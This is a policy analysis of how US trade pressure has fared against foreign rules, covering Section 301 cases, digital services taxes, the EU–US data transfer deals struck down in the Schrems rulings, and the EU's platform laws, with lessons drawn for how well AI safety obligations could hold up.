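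One review suggests that governments have formally conceded little in return. *Trump’s Vaunted ‘Trade Deals’ Are Much Less than Meet the Eye* (Lincicome, 2026) covers more than 20 deals announced in 2025 and finds that only four had progressed much beyond a press release. Only the EU's was legally binding, and it left out the food-safety rules that American farmers have complained about for decades. On the British deal, a parliamentary committee reported no progress on non-tariff barriers, and the digital services tax was still in place. Lincicome writes for the Cato Institute, which favours free trade and opposes the tariffs, and the review does not code outcomes systematically. It also looks mainly at formal commitments, so it could easily miss a regulator that had quietly opened fewer cases.

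Even so, the pattern resembles the 30 paper agreements in the older data. Governments made promises to get a lower tariff and then were slow to act on them. They may have learned that a concession gives them little security. American Action Forum's *The New Section 301 Tariff Regime* notes that many of the countries in the new investigations had already made deals or pledged investments to reduce the earlier tariffs.

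### From goods disputes to AI rules

The 42% success rate for disputes that were not about border measures is a reasonable starting point for AI safety obligations, but it needs several adjustments. The sample mixes very different demands. In the intellectual property cases, for example, the United States wanted other countries to pass stronger laws, so its successes there are not evidence that pressure weakens regulation.

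Only a few of the cases involved public health or safety, and their results were mixed. Elliott and Richardson's statistical model gave Washington a 73% chance of success against Thailand's ban on imported cigarettes, but they coded the outcome as a failure. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. But in a dispute over European standards for meatpacking plants, where the model gave Washington only a 15% chance, the two sides reached a partial settlement and agreed to apply the standards on the principle of "equivalency". An AI dispute could end similarly, with a government keeping its testing requirement but accepting tests done in the United States.

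The pressure is also much greater now. In a 1995 dispute with Canada over a country-music television channel, the United States planned retaliation covering $130 million of trade. Its forced-labour tariffs of July 2026 covered nearly all American imports. Washington was more reluctant to break trade law in the 1990s. In 1995 it threatened Japanese luxury cars with prohibitive tariffs that would have violated its WTO commitments, but backed down when Japan refused to give way. A government today would be unwise to expect the same restraint.

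These differences point in opposite directions, and there are too few similar cases to measure them. If Washington made a sustained, formal demand to weaken an AI safety obligation, a reasonable estimate of its chance of getting at least part of what it wanted is 25% to 50%. Outright repeal looks considerably less likely, since Washington got nearly everything it asked for in only 13% of the older cases.

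That estimate applies only after Washington has made such a demand. If, for illustration, the chance of a demand against a particular safety duty over the next few years is one in five, the chance that Washington makes a formal demand and the duty is then diluted is between 5% and 10%. Quiet changes in enforcement and bills that ministers decide not to introduce would add to that risk, but the historical data give no way to estimate how common they are.

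## Digital services taxes, 2019 to 2026

For seven years, under presidents of both parties, the United States has asked other countries to drop their digital services taxes, usually while threatening tariffs. It has formally challenged eight countries that had such a tax in force, and two of them, Canada and India, have since repealed it. That 25% success rate is lower than the 42% in the older disputes about domestic policy, but the 42% also counts partial concessions, and eight countries are too few to conclude much from the difference.

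### A tax on revenue

A country can usually tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office, but a search engine can earn a great deal from a country's users without one. Binkley (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*, quotes the British government's complaint that profits were taxed in a different place from where the value behind them was created.

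A digital services tax avoids this problem by taxing revenue. France charges 3% on revenue from online marketplaces, targeted advertising and sales of user data. A company with €1 billion of such revenue from French users owes €30 million, even if it makes a loss. That is 10% of its profit if it makes €300 million on those sales, and 60% if it makes €50 million. Companies can deduct the payment from their taxable income in France. At the 2019 corporate rate of 33.3%, the deduction would cut this company's corporate tax by about €10 million, but only if it had enough taxable profit in France.

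USTR's *Report on France's Digital Services Tax* (2019) argued mainly that the tax discriminated against American companies, though it also objected to taxing revenue at all. The tax applied only to groups that earned more than €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France from the taxed services. USTR expected 27 groups to pay, 17 of them American. In targeted advertising, eight of the nine groups were American. French ministers called it the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and the government's website illustrated the proposal with the four companies' logos.

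When France published its proposal in March 2019, Bruno Le Maire, then finance minister, defended the thresholds as a way to protect start-ups and small firms. The ten other groups included Alibaba of China, Zalando of Germany and Criteo of France, so a company did not have to be American to owe the tax. A European Commission spokesperson similarly defended EU digital rules in December 2025, telling Accounting Today that they apply equally to all companies.

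This is a good defence of a size threshold, but it doesn't explain why France measured size as it did. France's model, an EU-wide proposal, counted a company's total revenue, whereas the French law counted only revenue from the taxed services. The change spared large French groups that sell online advertising or run a marketplace as a sideline. Carrefour, a grocery chain with nearly €78 billion in revenue, would owe nothing on its online marketplace. According to USTR, France never publicly explained the change. People drafting an AI safety law can avoid this weakness by basing the threshold on what a model can do and by keeping company names out of their speeches.

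### From the French tax to the 2021 truce

President Emmanuel Macron signed France's digital services tax into law on 24 July 2019. USTR had opened a Section 301 investigation two weeks earlier, and in December it found the tax unreasonable or discriminatory. It proposed duties of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, according to BDO's *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariffs on $1.3 Billion of French Goods* (2020). France then agreed to keep negotiating and suspended the tax for the rest of 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). USTR still expected France to collect about $450 million from American companies for 2020, so the suspension seems to have only postponed payments.

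In July 2020 USTR settled on a much milder 25% duty on $1.3 billion of goods such as handbags and cosmetics, leaving out champagne and cheese. It suspended the duty for up to 180 days to allow more talks. In January 2021, the day after the duty was due to start, USTR announced an indefinite suspension in *Suspension of Tariff Action in France Digital Services Tax Investigation* (2021).

By then USTR was investigating ten more jurisdictions that had adopted or were considering a similar tax. It found against the six that had one: Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. It closed the other four cases, on Brazil, the Czech Republic, Indonesia and the EU as a whole, because none of them had gone ahead with the tax (USTR, 2021). These four could be examples of regulatory chill, but the EU's failure to get the unanimous support it needed from member governments was enough to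 stop its plan.

In June 2021 the Biden administration set 25% duties on goods from the six countries and immediately suspended them. The figures below come from USTR's *Notice of Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2020) for France and from WilmerHale's *USTR Completes Section 301 Investigations of Digital Services Taxes in Six Jurisdictions* (2021) for the others. The duty column is a simple calculation that assumes imports would not fall.

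| Country | Goods on the tariff list | 25% duty on those goods | Yearly tax on US companies (USTR estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | $1,300m | $325m | $450m |
| United Kingdom | $887m | $222m | $325m |
| Italy | $386m | $97m | $140m |
| Spain | $324m | $81m | $155m |
| Turkey | $310m | $78m | $160m |
| India | $119m | $30m | $55m |
| Austria | $65m | $16m | $45m |

In each of the seven countries, the threatened duty would have raised less than the tax. The totals were about $850 million and $1.33 billion. Each government could in principle have used the tax to compensate the affected exporters and had money left over. Exporters might have lost more than the amount of the duty, since a 25% duty can end some sales altogether. Even so, threats of this size gave governments little reason to back down.

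Talks at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that hosts negotiations on international tax, paused the dispute. On 8 October 2021 more than 130 jurisdictions agreed on the outline of a new system. Its first part, Pillar One, would let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits based on where the companies' customers are. In return, governments would remove their digital services taxes once a treaty took effect. They also promised not to introduce new ones until the end of 2023 or until the treaty took effect, whichever came first.

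USTR's *Termination of Actions in the Section 301 Digital Services Tax Investigations* (2021) describes a side deal with Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. They could keep their digital services taxes until Pillar One began, and companies could credit some of what they paid in the meantime against their future Pillar One bills. The United States dropped its suspended duties and promised not to impose new ones over these taxes before Pillar One began. Turkey and India made similar agreements in November 2021.

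Governments extended the deadline, but Pillar One never took effect. The Europeans therefore kept their digital services taxes, which they had promised to repeal in return for Washington giving up its tariffs. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, complained that the United States had suspended retaliation for talks that "have yet to produce results". In the older Section 301 cases, governments often signed agreements and then failed to carry them out, but the Europeans broke no promise, because their commitment to repeal depended on a treaty that also needed American support.

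### The 2025 memorandum and two repeals

On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that reopened the dispute. According to Allen, Leiter and colleagues in *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes*, it directed USTR to renew its cases against France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom, and to consider action against Canada under the US–Mexico–Canada trade agreement. The memorandum also covered foreign fines and regulations that fall on American technology companies. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU would "respond swiftly and decisively" to unjustified measures.

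USTR does not seem to have followed through on the six renewals. In April 2026, the latest entry on its *Section 301* docket for these taxes was still from November 2021. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said in April 2026 that he had possible actions on digital barriers "in draft" and would use them if negotiations failed (Hubacker, 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). Most of the pressure came through the wider tariff negotiations instead.

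Canada felt the pressure over digital services taxes most directly. In July 2023, it refused to join 138 other jurisdictions in delaying new digital services taxes until at least 2025. Its own 3% tax became law in June 2024 and applied to revenue from January 2022 onwards. The Biden administration requested formal consultations in August 2024, but Canada kept the tax. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, Trump suspended trade talks with Canada over the tax. Canada announced on 29 June that it would repeal the tax, and the talks restarted the next day.

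Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was wrong when he said at the time that European countries had not applied their taxes retroactively. France's tax reached back about seven months, and USTR's 2019 report had complained about this at length. Bessent still had a point, because Canada's tax reached back much further, to cover two and a half years.

Canada's parliament completed the repeal in March 2026, and the tax agency began refunding about C$647 million. The concession did not end the tariff dispute. On 1 August 2025 Trump raised the emergency tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October he broke off the talks again over a television advertisement. In the earlier inequality, s is the chance that the tariff comes back after a concession. A Canadian minister could reasonably have put it well above zero.

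India's case is harder to interpret. It had a 2% levy on foreign e-commerce companies, which USTR investigated in 2020, and an older 6% levy on online advertising. It abolished the e-commerce levy from August 2024, citing the burden on business, and the advertising levy from 1 April 2025. Trump's February memorandum had left India off its list, and Allen and colleagues suggest this was because the two governments had just agreed to negotiate a trade deal. The advertising levy ended one day before Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, so the wish for a good start to those negotiations probably contributed to its repeal. If India hoped for an exemption, it didn't get one, because the announcement included a 26% tariff on Indian goods.

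The United Kingdom kept its digital services tax when it reached a tariff deal with Washington in May 2025, although American officials had plainly wanted it gone. The tax is 2% of the revenue of search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces, with thresholds of £500 million worldwide and £25 million in the UK, according to WITA's *Report on the United Kingdom's Digital Services Tax*. It raised £358 million in its first year.

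### The 100% threats of June 2026

On 15 June 2026, just before a G7 summit in France, Trump told the New York Post that he would put a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its digital services tax. Macron refused, saying "that's not how it works" and that Europe and the United States had only just concluded a tariff agreement, according to Xinhua's *Trump threatens 100 pct tariff on French wines, champagnes ahead of G7* (2026). French wine already faced a 15% tariff, which French officials were trying to eliminate. The United States takes 21% of French wine and spirits exports, more than any other country, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on French wines over digital tax* (2026).

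Eleven days later Trump widened the threat. He said any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies would face a 100% tariff on all its goods, and that the tariff would override existing trade deals. He singled out European countries where he said such taxes were "imminent". Poland was planning a 3% tax on companies with worldwide revenue above €1 billion, and Belgium's parliament had just received a bill for a 3% tax.

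TaxProf Blog (2026) observed that the EU had just finalised its tariff cuts under the Turnberry deal, which did not cover digital services taxes. It suggested that Trump might be reopening the subject now that he had secured those cuts. This gave governments reason to doubt that the deal would settle their trade relations with Washington.

The threats were much larger than those of 2020 and 2021, but less credible. The Supreme Court had removed the emergency powers in February, and Binkley reported that it was unclear how Trump would impose the tariff. Using Section 301 would have required an investigation and a finding against each country that did not already have one. France already had a 2019 finding against it, but USTR had closed that action as part of the truce.

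In July, the tax scholar Herzfeld (2026) judged in *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games* that countries with these taxes "don't seem cowed" and had mostly kept them. The Section 301 actions Washington took or announced in July and November concerned forced labour, technology fines and excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital services taxes. As of early December 2026, Trump does not appear to have imposed a 100% tariff over any digital services tax.

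The table applies the four questions to each country.

| Country and tax | Threat | Outcome | Did Washington demand a change? | Did a change follow the demand? | Was there a sufficient domestic cause? | Is there a written concession or testimony? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 3% | 25% duties, 2020; 100% on wine, 2026 | Paused during 2020, then kept | Yes | Only the pause | Unclear for the pause | Promise to repeal under Pillar One |
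| United Kingdom, 2% | 25% duties, 2021; 2025 memorandum | Kept | Yes | No change | Does not arise | Promise to repeal under Pillar One |
| Austria, 5%; Italy, 3%; Spain, 3%; Turkey, 7.5% | 25% duties, 2021; 2025 memorandum | All in force in September 2025 | Yes | No repeal | Does not arise | Promises to repeal under Pillar One |
| India, 2% and 6% | 25% duties, 2021; general tariffs, 2025 | Repealed in 2024 and 2025 | Yes, most clearly on the 2% levy | Yes, after years | Possibly | Pillar One promise; no known tariff cut in return |
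| Canada, 3% | Suspension of trade talks, June 2025 | Withdrawn in June 2025, repealed in March 2026 | Yes | Yes, within two days | No | Yes, Canada tied the repeal to the talks |
| Brazil, Czech Republic, Indonesia and EU, planned | Investigations, 2020 | Not adopted by March 2021 | Yes | Unclear | Yes for the EU, unclear for the rest | None known |
| Poland and Belgium, 3% planned | 100% on all goods, June 2026 | Plans still alive in July 2026 | Yes | No change by July | Does not arise | None known |

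Of the countries in the table, only Canada clearly conceded to trade pressure. India probably conceded, at least on the 6% levy. In the four cases that USTR closed, an investigation may have discouraged a ministry from going ahead with a tax, but only people inside those ministries would know whether it did.

### Why Canada yielded and France did not

Export dependence is probably the largest part of the explanation. Canada's goods exports to the United States were worth nearly a fifth of its national product in 2024, and France's less than 2%. Elliott and Richardson's estimate from the older Section 301 cases implies that this gap would make Canada about 30 percentage points more likely to concede than France. The figure is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates from cases in the 1970s through the 1990s to a very large difference between two countries. French winemakers depend heavily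 on American buyers, but they are one industry in a large economy, and France could compensate them.

Timing also worked against Canada. Trump acted three days before companies had to make their first payments, which covered several years at once, so Canada had to choose quickly between collecting the money and continuing the talks. France had been collecting its tax for years and could carry on. Trump had also already acted against Canada by stopping the talks, but had only threatened France. He had made similar threats before and had no obvious legal way to carry this one out.

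EU membership gave France limited protection. The Commission negotiates tariffs for all member states, so France could point to a deal that already capped most tariffs at 15%. Washington wanted to keep that deal, and targeting French wine risked reopening it. But the United States can still target goods that one member state makes, as the 2020 list of French products shows. The United Kingdom kept its tax from outside the EU, which suggests that a country can hold out without the bloc's protection if it depends on the American market much less than Canada does.

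Revenue does not explain why Canada defended its digital services tax less firmly than France did, since Canada stood to collect more. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion from 2023 to 2027, or about C$1.4 billion a year. USTR expected France to collect a little over $500 million from American companies in 2021. But Canada's expected revenue was small compared with its trade with the United States, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

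Domestic opposition to the tax may have mattered as well. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce had opposed it from the start, and Google had added a 2.5% surcharge to Canadian advertisements to cover it, so some of the cost fell on Canadian businesses. These groups could not stop the tax on their own, but they made it easier for the government to drop it once Trump had increased the pressure to do so.

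### How far a tax resembles a safety rule

A government can put a figure on the revenue it would lose by dropping a digital services tax. Canada's finance minister could compare C$1.4 billion a year with the value of a trade deal, and could look for the same money elsewhere. An AI safety obligation has no such figure, which makes it harder to defend in cabinet when the trade minister has an estimate of the tariff's cost. Finance ministries also want the revenue from a tax, which may be part of why seven of the eight countries kept theirs through the first round of threats.

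The United States has a stronger motive to oppose a digital services tax than an AI safety rule. USTR expected the seven taxes in the 2020 and 2021 cases to cost American companies over $1.3 billion a year, and a testing duty would probably cost the few developers it covers far less. The record on digital services taxes may therefore overstate how hard the United States would push against a safety rule. It may also overstate how hard another government would defend one.

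Repealing a digital services tax is also easier to undo than suspending an AI testing requirement. Canada could refund the companies that had paid, and a later government could bring the tax back, having lost only the revenue from the years in between. If a government suspended a testing requirement for two years, developers could release untested models during that time, and anyone who had downloaded the weights of a dangerous one would still have them when the requirement returned.

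## Privacy Shield and the courts that struck down transatlantic data deals

The EU treaties protect personal data and individuals can go to court to enforce that protection, whereas nobody could sue to keep Canada's digital services tax when Canada dropped it. The European Commission has approved the free flow of personal data to the United States three times, in 2000, 2016 and 2023. The EU's highest court annulled the first two approvals, and an appeal over the third is pending.

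### How an adequacy decision works

EU law restricts sending personal data abroad because a company could otherwise escape the rules by processing the data somewhere else. An adequacy decision is a European Commission finding that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Without one, a company can still use standard contractual clauses, a contract text approved by the Commission, but must check whether the other country's law allows the recipient to follow the clauses. The law also makes exceptions for necessary transfers, such as those needed to book a hotel.

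The Commission had strong reasons to keep the easier route open. Almost every business now exchanges personal data, as Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) points out, and the cost of an interruption is hard to predict. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had joined Safe Harbour, the first of the three deals. They included Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and European companies with American subsidiaries. Some members used the scheme to send staff records across the Atlantic. Ending it would therefore have hurt businesses on both sides.

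### Safe Harbour and the 2015 ruling

Under Safe Harbour, an American company promised to follow a set of privacy principles and certified its own compliance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, could act against companies that broke the promise. But the principles did not bind the US government, and companies had to disregard them whenever they conflicted with American national security requirements.

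In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting. The European Commission reported that November that every company involved in PRISM, one of the agency's programmes, appeared to be a Safe Harbour member. It also found that Europeans had no legal way to see, correct or delete the data the agency held on them. The Commission concluded that Safe Harbour "cannot be maintained" as it stood, but that revoking it would harm the member companies. It left the scheme running and opened talks with Washington.

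Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, had already complained to the data protection regulator in Ireland, where Facebook has its European subsidiary. The regulator rejected his complaint because the European Commission had found American protection adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

In *Schrems*, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Safe Harbour decision on 6 October 2015. The Court required a foreign country to provide, through its own law or its international commitments, protection that is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's and works in practice. The European Commission had never found that the United States met this standard, having examined only the scheme itself. The Court also said that a law violates the essence of the right to private life if it allows generalised access to the content of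 people's communications, and the essence of the right to judicial protection if it gives people no way to challenge surveillance.

The ruling also reduced the Commission's freedom to decide. Judges would review adequacy decisions strictly and take later events into account, and the Commission would have to recheck a decision whenever evidence raised a doubt. National regulators would have to examine complaints even where an adequacy decision existed. If Putnam is right about discretion, these limits should have made it harder for Washington to pressure the Commission.

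### Privacy Shield and the 2020 ruling

The Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, nine months later. The main new safeguard against surveillance was an Ombudsperson in the US State Department who would handle complaints from Europeans. The Commission also relied on PPD-28, a 2014 presidential directive that set some limits on intelligence gathering. But Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act still authorised the PRISM surveillance programme, and Executive Order 12333 still allowed agencies to collect data in transit to the United States.

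Schrems revised his complaint, and it reached the Court of Justice of the European Union again as *Case C-311/18* (2020). The Court applied its earlier test to the details of American law. Under Section 702, a special US court approved whole surveillance programmes once a year, without checking whether the agencies had properly targeted individuals. PPD-28 permitted bulk collection and, as the US government conceded, gave people no rights they could enforce in court. The Secretary of State appointed the Ombudsperson, who had no particular protection against dismissal and no evident power to issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies. The Court annulled Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020.

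The court also refused to keep Privacy Shield in force for a transition period, reasoning that the exceptions for necessary transfers would prevent a legal vacuum. But it upheld standard contractual clauses, provided that companies stop a transfer when foreign law prevents the recipient from honouring the contract. If a company continues the transfer, the regulator must suspend or ban it.

That condition could have interrupted many data transfers, but enforcement was slow. In May 2023, the Irish regulator finally ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to suspend its transfers and fined the company €1.2 billion. The order gave Meta several months to comply, and the third deal took effect before the deadline.

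### The 2023 framework

President Joe Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a political agreement in March 2022. Biden implemented the American side that October with Executive Order 14086, which limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for a list of objectives. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, a regulation by the US attorney general created the Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Unlike the Ombudsperson, the court can issue decisions that bind the intelligence agencies. On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted its third adequacy decision, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, against the European Parliament's non-binding advice.

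The executive order answered many of the Court's objections, but it is not a statute. Agencies can still collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval, and the president can secretly add to the list of objectives. The review court is part of the Justice Department. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), from Schrems's campaign group noyb, calls the framework "largely a copy" of the annulled deals. This is too harsh, because the review court has powers that the Ombudsperson lacked. But noyb is right that those powers depend on an order that any president can change alone.

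### Latombe and the appeal

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, challenged the framework as a private individual. Schrems had reached the Court of Justice through an Irish court, whereas Latombe sued directly in the EU's General Court, which ranks below it. The Commission argued that he had no standing, according to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*. The General Court dismissed his claim on 3 September 2025 without deciding that point. It held that the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges did not undermine their independence, and that judicial review after bulk collection was enough.

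Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, found the General Court's reasoning less demanding than that of the two Schrems rulings. The General Court also judged American law as it stood in July 2023, although the Court of Justice had said in 2015 that later events count. The date could decide the case because President Trump has since removed several members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has a role in choosing the review court's judges, and left the board unable to function.

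Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds. He disputes the independence of the review court's judges and argues that a body created by executive order is not a tribunal established by law. He also objects to bulk collection without prior authorisation and to the president's power to update the objectives in secret. The Court of Justice had not ruled by late November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

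A second problem arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The FTC polices the companies in the framework, and EU law makes independent supervision a key part of any adequacy assessment. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter to the Commission on behalf of the EU's data protection authorities, Talus (2026) pointed out that the 2023 decision expressly relies on the commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asked for a close assessment.

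Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, said in November that the assessment was continuing and that the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, similarly argue that the mechanism for surveillance complaints survives. They may well be right, but their argument does not answer the objection about the FTC. Verfassungsblog suggests that a president could restore the agency's independence in privacy cases by executive order, though it describes this as unlikely. Schrems is preparing a new challenge based on the ruling.

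### Whether the Commission gave way

Critics say the Commission accepted weak protection for commercial and diplomatic reasons. The best evidence is its own 2013 statement on Safe Harbour, in which it identified the problem but cited companies' interests as a reason not to revoke the scheme. Safe Harbour stayed in force for almost two more years, until the Court struck it down. The EU and the United States had also opened talks on a large trade agreement in July 2013, which gave the Commission another reason to avoid a dispute with the United States, although no public document connects the talks to its decision to keep Safe Harbour.

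The Commission defends itself by saying that it negotiated real improvements. After its first review of the 2023 framework, it concluded that American authorities had put every element in place, including limits on intelligence access and an independent complaints process, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. Also, revoking Safe Harbour in 2013 would not by itself have ended American surveillance, and would have removed a chance to bargain over it.

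This defence is fairly strong for the 2023 decision, which the General Court upheld on the facts of that year. It is weaker for the years before 2015, when the Commission kept the easier transfer route open while it negotiated. The significant American concessions came after the Court closed that route.

The Commission now faces a similar choice. It has a documented reason to doubt the framework, but a suspension would affect more than 3,700 participating organisations. WSGR Data Advisor's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls Into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026) describes suspension or repeal of the decision as unlikely "in the current geopolitical context". The Commission's assessment is still open after five months, which could mean that it is working carefully or that it is waiting for the judges to rule.

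None of this is clear evidence of trade linkage. The US government wanted all three deals but does not seem to have threatened tariffs to get them. European companies wanted them too, and their demand may have been enough to secure the deals. The cases are more useful as evidence of what happens to a rule when the executive has commercial reasons to relax it, whether those reasons are domestic or foreign.

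### The 2018 model clauses

In 2018 the European Commission adopted model clauses meant to keep privacy rules out of trade bargaining. One bans laws that force companies to store or process data inside a country. Another lets each side adopt whatever privacy safeguards it considers appropriate, including limits on data transfers, and provides that nothing in the trade agreement affects them. This leaves the judgement to each country, whereas under the WTO's rules on services a country may have to convince a panel that its privacy measure is necessary.

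Later agreements with New Zealand and Chile stay close to the model, but the EU–UK trade agreement of December 2020 protects privacy measures only if a country's law offers companies some generally available way to transfer data. The EU's 2024 data protocol with Japan has a similar condition. EU law already meets this condition through standard contractual clauses, so the change has little effect for now. But a trade panel could rule on whether the condition is met, which the Commission's original wording was meant to prevent.

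These clauses also protect only against legal claims brought under the agreements that contain them. The EU has no such agreement with the United States, and even if it did, the clause would not stop a president from imposing a tariff.

### How much protection the courts gave

The Commission could not concede permanently because the treaties contained a right, a person could invoke it, and a court could annul the deal. The treaty right matters because ordinary legislation cannot remove it. Schrems has pointed out that dropping the requirement of independent oversight would take a unanimous vote of the member states to change the treaties. A trade commissioner cannot offer such a change in a tariff negotiation.

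The Court also did not have to weigh the cost of a trade dispute, as a government would. The judges asked only whether American data protection was essentially equivalent to the EU's. It may have been easier for them to be strict because companies could still transfer data under standard contractual clauses after the annulment.

The courts were slow to provide this protection, however. Safe Harbour operated for fifteen years and Privacy Shield for four. Since July 2000, one or another of the three deals has been in force about 86% of the time. If an intelligence agency copied data that companies sent under a deal that was later annulled, nobody can take that data back. Courts this slow can prevent a permanent concession, but a government can still benefit from a temporary one for many years.

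AI safety obligations mostly lack the features that helped Schrems. The EU AI Act is ordinary legislation, which the Parliament and the member governments can amend without changing the EU treaties. The act as passed in 2024 gives companies that build on a general-purpose model a specific right to complain about its developer, but gives the public no equivalent right. Data protection law requires a regulator to examine an individual's complaint and lets that person go to court if the regulator rejects it. Schrems could therefore challenge a regulator's failure to act, which is the form a quiet concession on AI enforcement would probably take.

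Proving an injury would also be harder. Schrems did not have to show that anyone had read his messages, because the EU Court of Justice treats interference with personal data as enough, even if the data are not sensitive and the person suffered no harm. Someone worried about an inadequately tested AI model would have to argue that a higher risk of a future accident already violates a right. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a comparable argument about climate change from a Swiss association, but it ruled that the complaints of the four women who had sued alongside the association were inadmissible.

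## The EU's platform laws under tariff pressure

A rival that thinks Google has broken the Digital Markets Act (DMA) can send its evidence to the European Commission. Unlike the Irish regulator in Schrems's case, the Commission does not have to follow it up, and it has similar freedom under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The United States has demanded softer enforcement of both laws since early 2025, and the Commission could deliver much of that without asking anyone for a vote.

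### What the two laws require

The DMA applies to companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". To qualify, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, published in June 2026, a company must have had a yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years running or have a market value of at least €75 billion. It must also run a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

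A gatekeeper must let other companies' products work with its own and let users take their data elsewhere. It may not rank its own services above competitors' services, or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its app store. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission must show that a company dominates a market and has abused that position, which can take most of a decade. The DMA's duties apply as soon as the Commission designates the company, and the company cannot defend a banned practice by arguing that it helps competition. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences.

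The DSA deals with content. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their service could contribute to serious harm, such as the spread of illegal material, interference in elections or damage to children's health. They must also reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, publish an archive of the advertisements they carry and give qualified researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. The annual risk assessment is the part of the platform laws most like an AI safety obligation, because it requires a company to investigate how its product could cause large-scale harm.

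### The American case and the Commission's reply

ITIF argues that the DMA is discriminatory, partly because five of the seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) are American and run 21 of the 23 services the law covers. The other two gatekeepers are ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Booking.com, which is Dutch.

The count alone proves little, because a law on the largest platforms will cover their owners whatever their nationality. ITIF has better evidence about intent. Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the law through the European Parliament, wanted it to focus on "the top five" companies and opposed adding a European one just to "appease the U.S." ITIF also points out that the thresholds measure a company's overall size, not its power in a particular market. A European firm could dominate its own field, as ITIF suggests SAP and Spotify may do,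 and still have no duties under the DMA. The UK's equivalent law avoids this objection by requiring the regulator to show "substantial and entrenched market power" before imposing duties.

Critics also object to fines based on worldwide turnover because these fines weigh most on companies that earn most of their money outside Europe. The EU can reasonably answer that a fine based on European sales alone might not deter a company that changes its products globally.

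The cost of compliance is much less certain than either side suggests. ITIF cites industry estimates that the DMA costs each American gatekeeper about $200 million a year, or $1 billion for all five. Steptoe estimates that the DMA and DSA together cost American companies up to $50 billion a year, but it assumes that they spend 2% of their worldwide revenue on compliance. Including the DSA can hardly explain a fiftyfold difference.

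The Commission usually replies that both laws apply equally to every company, and it did so again in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). This defends the DSA better than the DMA, because the DSA's rules for the largest platforms also cover European and Chinese shops such as Zalando and Temu.

American criticism of the DSA is mostly about speech. Agence Europe's *US House of Representatives investigates “European threat” to freedom of expression* recounts that the US House Judiciary Committee published a report in July 2025 calling the law a "global censorship regime". A Commission spokesperson told Tech Policy Press that the charge was "complete nonsense" and that the law lets users challenge removals. Data from TikTok and Meta showed that platforms had reversed 35% of the removals that users contested. That figure is good evidence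 that the complaints process works, but weaker evidence against the censorship charge, because it also means that the platforms had wrongly removed many of those posts, and it leaves out users who never complained.

No redrafting of the thresholds would fully resolve the American objection. Greer said in April 2026 that he wanted Congress to set the rules for American technology companies, "and not foreign jurisdictions", according to *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026). On that principle, even a neutral foreign law on AI testing would be objectionable if it bound an American developer.

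### What the Turnberry statement promised

The Greek newspaper Proto Thema reported that by the summer of 2025 American negotiators were using the tariff talks to seek looser EU rules on competition, online content and AI. The joint statement of 21 August 2025 covered the subject in one sentence, in which the two sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers".

The meaning of the sentence depends on the word "unjustified", which the statement does not define. Washington could read the sentence as a promise to change the DMA, and ITIF describes it as a high-level commitment that the EU has failed to honour. The Commission could read it as a promise about barriers that lack a good reason, which in its view include neither platform law. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Commission has since maintained that it is "implementing the commitments" in the statement.

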